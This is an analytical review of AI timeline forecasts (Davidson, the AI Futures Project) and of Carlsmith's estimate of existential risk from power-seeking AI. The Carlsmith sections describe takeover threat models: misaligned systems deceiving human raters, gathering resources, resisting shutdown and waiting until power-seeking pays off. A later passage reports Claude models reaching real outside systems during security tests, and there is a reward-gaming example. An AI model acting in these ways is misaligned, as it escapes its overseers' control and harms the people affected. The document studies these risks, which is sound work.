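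A third argument concerns what economists call the parallelisation penalty. Twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Davidson's setting of 0.7 means doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Kannegieter read the research literature as supporting something closer to 0.1, at which doubling them multiplies progress by 1.07. That change delays full automation by five years on Davidson's best-guess settings. Davidson allowed that his penalty might be too small, but pointed out that the average member of a human team gets worse as the team grows, while every copy of an AI is equally good. A severe penalty would also give AGI a larger advantage, since developers could run fewer copies at much higher speed.

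Kannegieter also thought that Davidson had overestimated how much automation would raise GDP, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could set chip-making back by about 20 months. Davidson agreed that his GDP assumptions were unrealistic but doubted that this mattered much, because the share of GDP invested in AI can grow far more than GDP itself.

Another critic found that the model's code estimates the compute needed for the easiest tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation. Raising the requirement for full automation therefore lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks, which it shouldn't. If full automation needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, and the requirement for 20% stays at 10^32, the requirement for 5% falls about twelvefold and the surge of investment comes about two and a half years sooner. Davidson replied that if tasks are spread out in difficulty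 above 20%, they probably are below it too. That is a reasonable default, but it produces misleading dates for anyone whose reasons for raising the requirement apply only to the hardest tasks. Removing the link lengthens takeoff in this example from 8.6 years to 11.

The same critic challenged one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a fixed AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. This holds in the model because useful AI arrives sooner and helps with the remaining work. But in the real world, whatever slows takeoff, such as firms struggling to use AI, could also reduce how much AI helps research, and then AGI would come later.

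### The model with newer data

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looked back at these models in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with the newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A 2025 rerun of the model shows where the shift comes from. Davidson's best-guess settings put full automation in 2040, and the rerun made two changes to them. The first raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's measurements. The original figure was lower partly because Davidson had used Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress. This change alone moved full automation to late 2034.

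The second change was to assume that the best models of late 2024, which had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute to train, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's framework puts about six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, so full automation would need only about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, far below Davidson's figure of 10^36. The second change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Their effects overlap, and the analyst credited the first change with about half of the total shift. The headline date of about 2030 is an average over three scenarios, in some of which progress slows.

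The growth rates come from measurements, but the 2.5% is a guess, and the analyst thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. The most aggressive scenario started at 10% and had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which by December was clearly not going to happen. The second change also removes the comparison with the brain, because it bases the training requirement on what AI can already do.

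Successor models differ on whether to keep Cotra's biological anchors. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, still takes its training requirement from Cotra's method and adds the effects of automation. Its median settings give AGI in 2034. The AI Futures Project kept effective compute and the feedback from automated research but dropped the biological anchors. Its December 2025 model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Lifland's median for it was mid-2032, after he added over a year to the model's result to account for possible mistakes and data shortages.

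The AI Futures Project is less confident than Davidson that software improvements alone would make progress faster and faster after AGI, which he thought more likely than not. In the newer model, once AI does the coding, the main limit is computing power for experiments, and the gains come from "research taste", or skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, and doublings would speed up in only 38% of simulations. But the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which Davidson included, and Lifland shortened his takeoff forecast to allow for them.

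The dates have since moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By mid-year the group preferred a different measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

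This calculation depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, while a METR study found as little as 1.04, which METR itself thought was too low. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time, the wait is more than three and a half years. The update also included the time it takes to retrain a model before it benefits from a new algorithm. Davidson had left this out, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

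### Signs of acceleration, and the sceptics

Progress on METR's coding tasks and other benchmarks has been faster since 2024, as Kokotajlo noted in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Davidson's feedback would produce faster progress, but so could other causes. Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing the speed-up to companies beginning to scale up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. He expected progress to slow again once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute.

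Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* likewise found that the acceleration coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for answering questions. One of its four metrics showed no acceleration. The mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang", presumably gains that developers could have made earlier, which might put progress in 2026 above the trend. Attributing the acceleration to automation would require evidence of how much slower the research would have gone without AI.

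Academics have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 under another definition. The AI Futures Project gives the survey little weight. Most experts seem not to have thought much about the question, and their answers varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability.

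Outperforming people at every task is a far broader milestone than automating coding, and the AI Futures Project's latest dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Davidson's milestone, which the 2025 rerun put at about 2030, is narrower too because it covers only cognitive tasks. But anyone who agrees with him that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year would probably not expect physical work to take another 17 years to automate. A forecaster who predicts 2047 has to expect a much larger training requirement, much less help from AI in research, or a long delay that the model leaves out.

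## Carlsmith's report: the chance of power-seeking AI by 2070

While Cotra and Davidson forecast what AI would be able to do, Carlsmith estimated the chance that humans would permanently lose control of it by 2070. He split this outcome into six premises, only the first of which is about timing. He then put a probability on each premise and multiplied the probabilities, which gave about 5%.

### Why three properties instead of AGI

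The argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system with the wrong objectives might try to get money, computing power or influence, and might resist being switched off, even if it didn't value power for its own sake. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear meltdown, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

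Carlsmith chose the three properties of an APS system because they are roughly the ones this argument depends on. A system has no reason to seek power unless it plans in pursuit of objectives and understands the world well enough to see that power would help. Advanced capabilities make the attempt worth worrying about. "AGI" would have been too narrow a term, because a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything.

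AlphaGo counts as a planner in Carlsmith's sense, since it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not necessarily planning, because it may not be choosing its words to achieve anything. To be strategically aware, a system must be able to predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use that understanding when it makes plans.

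Several systems can together qualify as an APS system. Suppose one program proposes strategies for a company, another predicts how those strategies would affect earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. None of these programs is running the company, but the combination might be an APS system.

### What the 65% rests on

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building APS systems would be possible and financially feasible before 2070. He discussed timing in a few paragraphs, citing three outside forecasts rather than building his own model. Cotra's model gave transformative AI more than a 65% chance by 2070. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and their median date for the first AGI was 2038.

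His third source was a 2017 survey of AI experts. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, it was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought these answers too inconsistent to deserve much weight.

None of these forecasts is about APS systems, so Carlsmith's 65% is a personal judgment. He invited readers to substitute their own number, though he thought it would be oddly confident to go below 10%.

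### The six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
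| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith expected strong incentives to build APS systems because planning and an understanding of the world are useful for many of the tasks people want AI to do, such as running companies or designing experiments. He used "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants a fire. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that specialised non-APS systems will be enough.

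Carlsmith gave two main reasons why alignment might be hard. First, developers have to train on a stand-in for what they want, such as human approval, and a capable system could earn approval by deceiving the people giving it. Second, even training on a good measure of success does not guarantee that a system learns the right objective. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception. Carlsmith still stayed below 50% because a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He thought training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expected tests to catch many problems before release.

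Carlsmith thought that if misaligned systems were tempting to use anyway, some careless company or government would probably use one. But he also thought smaller accidents might prompt people to act before a larger one, and that everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

A trillion dollars in damage is also only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the permanent defeat of humanity. After a frightening failure, governments could impose bans that had previously seemed out of the question. Carlsmith pointed to the reduced use of nuclear power after its accidents. A fast takeoff might leave too little time for such bans. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years, until seeking power was worth the risk. Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought very much about the final premise.

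Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He did not think the total was stable. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%.

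### How little depends on timing

If it were certain that people could build APS systems by 2070, and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 7.9%. Adding two percentage points for other routes would bring the total to just under 10%. A change in timelines alone therefore could not raise his 2021 estimate to the 2022 one. Carlsmith must have become more worried about a later step in the argument, or about routes outside it, but his note gives only the new total. With the first premise certain, raising the third from 40% to 51% would bring the product to just above 10%.

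Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report before his work at the AI Futures Project, also gave the first premise 65%, but his probabilities for all the premises multiplied to 30%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, how likely each premise was. They thought APS systems more likely than Carlsmith did, at 80%, but gave only a 1% chance of catastrophe. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate came from the fifth premise, to which they gave 5%. Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions.

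Timing can still matter indirectly. If APS systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2065, researchers have 35 fewer years to learn how to align them, so the later probabilities should be higher. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it does not update the 5% estimate. He added that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that he supported restraining its development until people understand much better how to build it safely. According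 to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

He has also criticised his own report for paying too little attention to the choice a misaligned AI would face. Even with a reason to want power, an AI that is not yet overwhelmingly powerful might do better by cooperating, because an attempt to gain power might fail.

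### Whether multiplication makes the answer too low

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% and thought the true figure was far higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributed part of the gap to the multi-stage fallacy. People dislike giving extreme probabilities, so someone trying to look uncertain might give each premise about 50%. Multiplying the probabilities then gives about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. He also argued that the later probabilities should rise sharply once the early premises have come true, since whoever predicted those steps was probably right about the rest.

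Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. In an appendix to the report, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also rewrote the argument as a list of ways for things to go well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Soares did not think the rewritten version helped, because any one item on Carlsmith's list is enough for safety, so moderate uncertainty about each item raises the estimated chance of survival. He wanted a list of things that must all go right, such as having at least 20 years to prepare, alignment being fairly easy, and researchers handling it competently. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that humanity might survive without all three going right.

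Carlsmith's broader answer was that some claims do require several things to happen, and in those cases you should multiply the probabilities. An example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought that AI arriving, alignment being hard, and people failing to cope were separate enough to count as three steps.

The three-premise version allows a direct comparison between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. When he tried all six premises, he got 69%, so splitting the argument further lowered his estimate by eight points. That is small next to the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, which they reached with the same number of premises. They mostly disagreed about how AI would develop. Soares expected AI to pass quickly from being unable to do a trillion dollars of damage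 to being able to kill everyone, with little chance of a useful warning in between. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about raising his probability for the fifth premise because trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control might go together more often than he had allowed.

Lifland objected that the premises may lead readers to picture one dangerous system and ask whether it would succeed, when safety requires reaching a state in which nobody goes on to release such a system. He recommended thinking about "win conditions", as in a board game. Carlsmith agreed that this state was important, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much else, including human misuse of AI. Lifland's point is a reason to assign higher probabilities to the fourth and fifth premises, because each additional developer is another chance for something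 to go wrong.

### The evidence for power-seeking

There has been little evidence about power-seeking AI beyond reasoning about incentives. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics. Hadshar found plenty of evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game learned to earn points by circling, crashing and catching fire instead of finishing the race. But Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in the real world. Language models had produced statements of willingness to acquire resources, but these might simply have reflected their training text.

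Hadshar considered the theoretical case much stronger. It includes proofs that, in certain mathematical settings, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep many options open. The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to proofs of this kind in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad had also reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at 0.00002%, the lowest exact figure from any reviewer. Results about most possible goals fall far short of predicting the goals that training actually produces, so the proofs are not sufficient on their own.

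One explanation for the lack of examples of power-seeking was that the systems of 2023 did not pursue goals consistently enough. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so this explanation is now weaker. If they still don't seek power, that should be stronger evidence against the risk than it was in 2023.

The most relevant later evidence comes from four accidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

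These incidents are real-world misalignment, which is stronger evidence than Hadshar had. But the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, whereas power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense would mean trying to gain or keep control because it would help them achieve an objective their designers had not intended. The incidents make careless deployment and poor control look more likely, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will seek power.

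### Do APS systems exist yet?

Carlsmith's first premise requires only that people can build APS systems, and by late 2026 existing AI meets a good part of the definition. His list of tasks that bring power includes scientific research. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that in October 2026 OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. In research mathematics, at least, AI now does things that the best people had failed to do. Mathematics brings less power than military strategy or persuasion, but the definition requires only some set of powerful tasks.

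Planning is easier to establish, since Carlsmith already counted what AlphaGo does as planning. The models in Anthropic's incidents were carrying out tasks in the outside world, which is much closer to what worried him than playing Go.

It is unclear whether current models have strategic awareness. They can explain why an agent might not want people to switch it off, but to be strategically aware they must also use that understanding in their own plans. The incidents are poor evidence that they do, because the models misjudged something as basic as whether their surroundings were real.

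AI agents also have gaps in ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), so the model still fell short on most projects. These failures matter more for Davidson's AGI, which has to do nearly everything, than for an APS system.

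The 65% probability for the first premise now looks much too low, with 44 years left until 2070. The second premise also looks more likely than it did, because companies are already competing to sell agents. But if both were certain and the other four probabilities stayed at their 2021 values, the product of all six would be 9.9%.

### Did the forecasts steer the money?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky, who had attacked the biological anchors approach four years earlier, accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement of letting bad forecasts control their funding. He criticised Cotra's report for its median forecast of transformative AI in 30 years, and Carlsmith's for its risk estimate of about 5%, which he considered a blatant case of the multi-stage fallacy. He recalled staff telling him in person that these forecasts represented Open Philanthropy's view and would affect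 MIRI's chances of a grant. He also said the organisation used its reputation to promote these views at the expense of better ones.

Yudkowsky asked for evidence against this. He wanted to know whether, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding or received the organisation's public backing. He did not think it was enough that colleagues had been free to disagree.

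Several people replied that they had. One said that many staff expected AI within 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios. Another had thought at the time that Carlsmith's report was silly, and believed that most people making AI grants had higher estimates than he did. These are recollections, and nobody in the discussion gave a breakdown of the grants. Yudkowsky also doubted that money given just in case would pay for the right work.

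When Cotra revised her timelines in 2022, she said the change would not affect spending on AI, because the limit was the capacity to find and assess grants. If so, a later median did not reduce what Open Philanthropy spent that year. It could still have influenced which projects the organisation funded, or how hard it had worked in earlier years to build that capacity.

The charge about publicity is stronger. If grantmakers privately expected earlier and more dangerous AI than the two reports forecast, outsiders who read the reports would have got the wrong impression. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so openly, because they feared drawing into AI others who did not yet appreciate the danger.

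Other outsiders' forecasts were further off. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had projected a $1 billion run by 2025. Cotra and Carlsmith had both publicly crossed Yudkowsky's thresholds with their 2022 revisions, before ChatGPT was released. But Carlsmith made his revision in a note added to his existing report, and people still quote his original 5% estimate.
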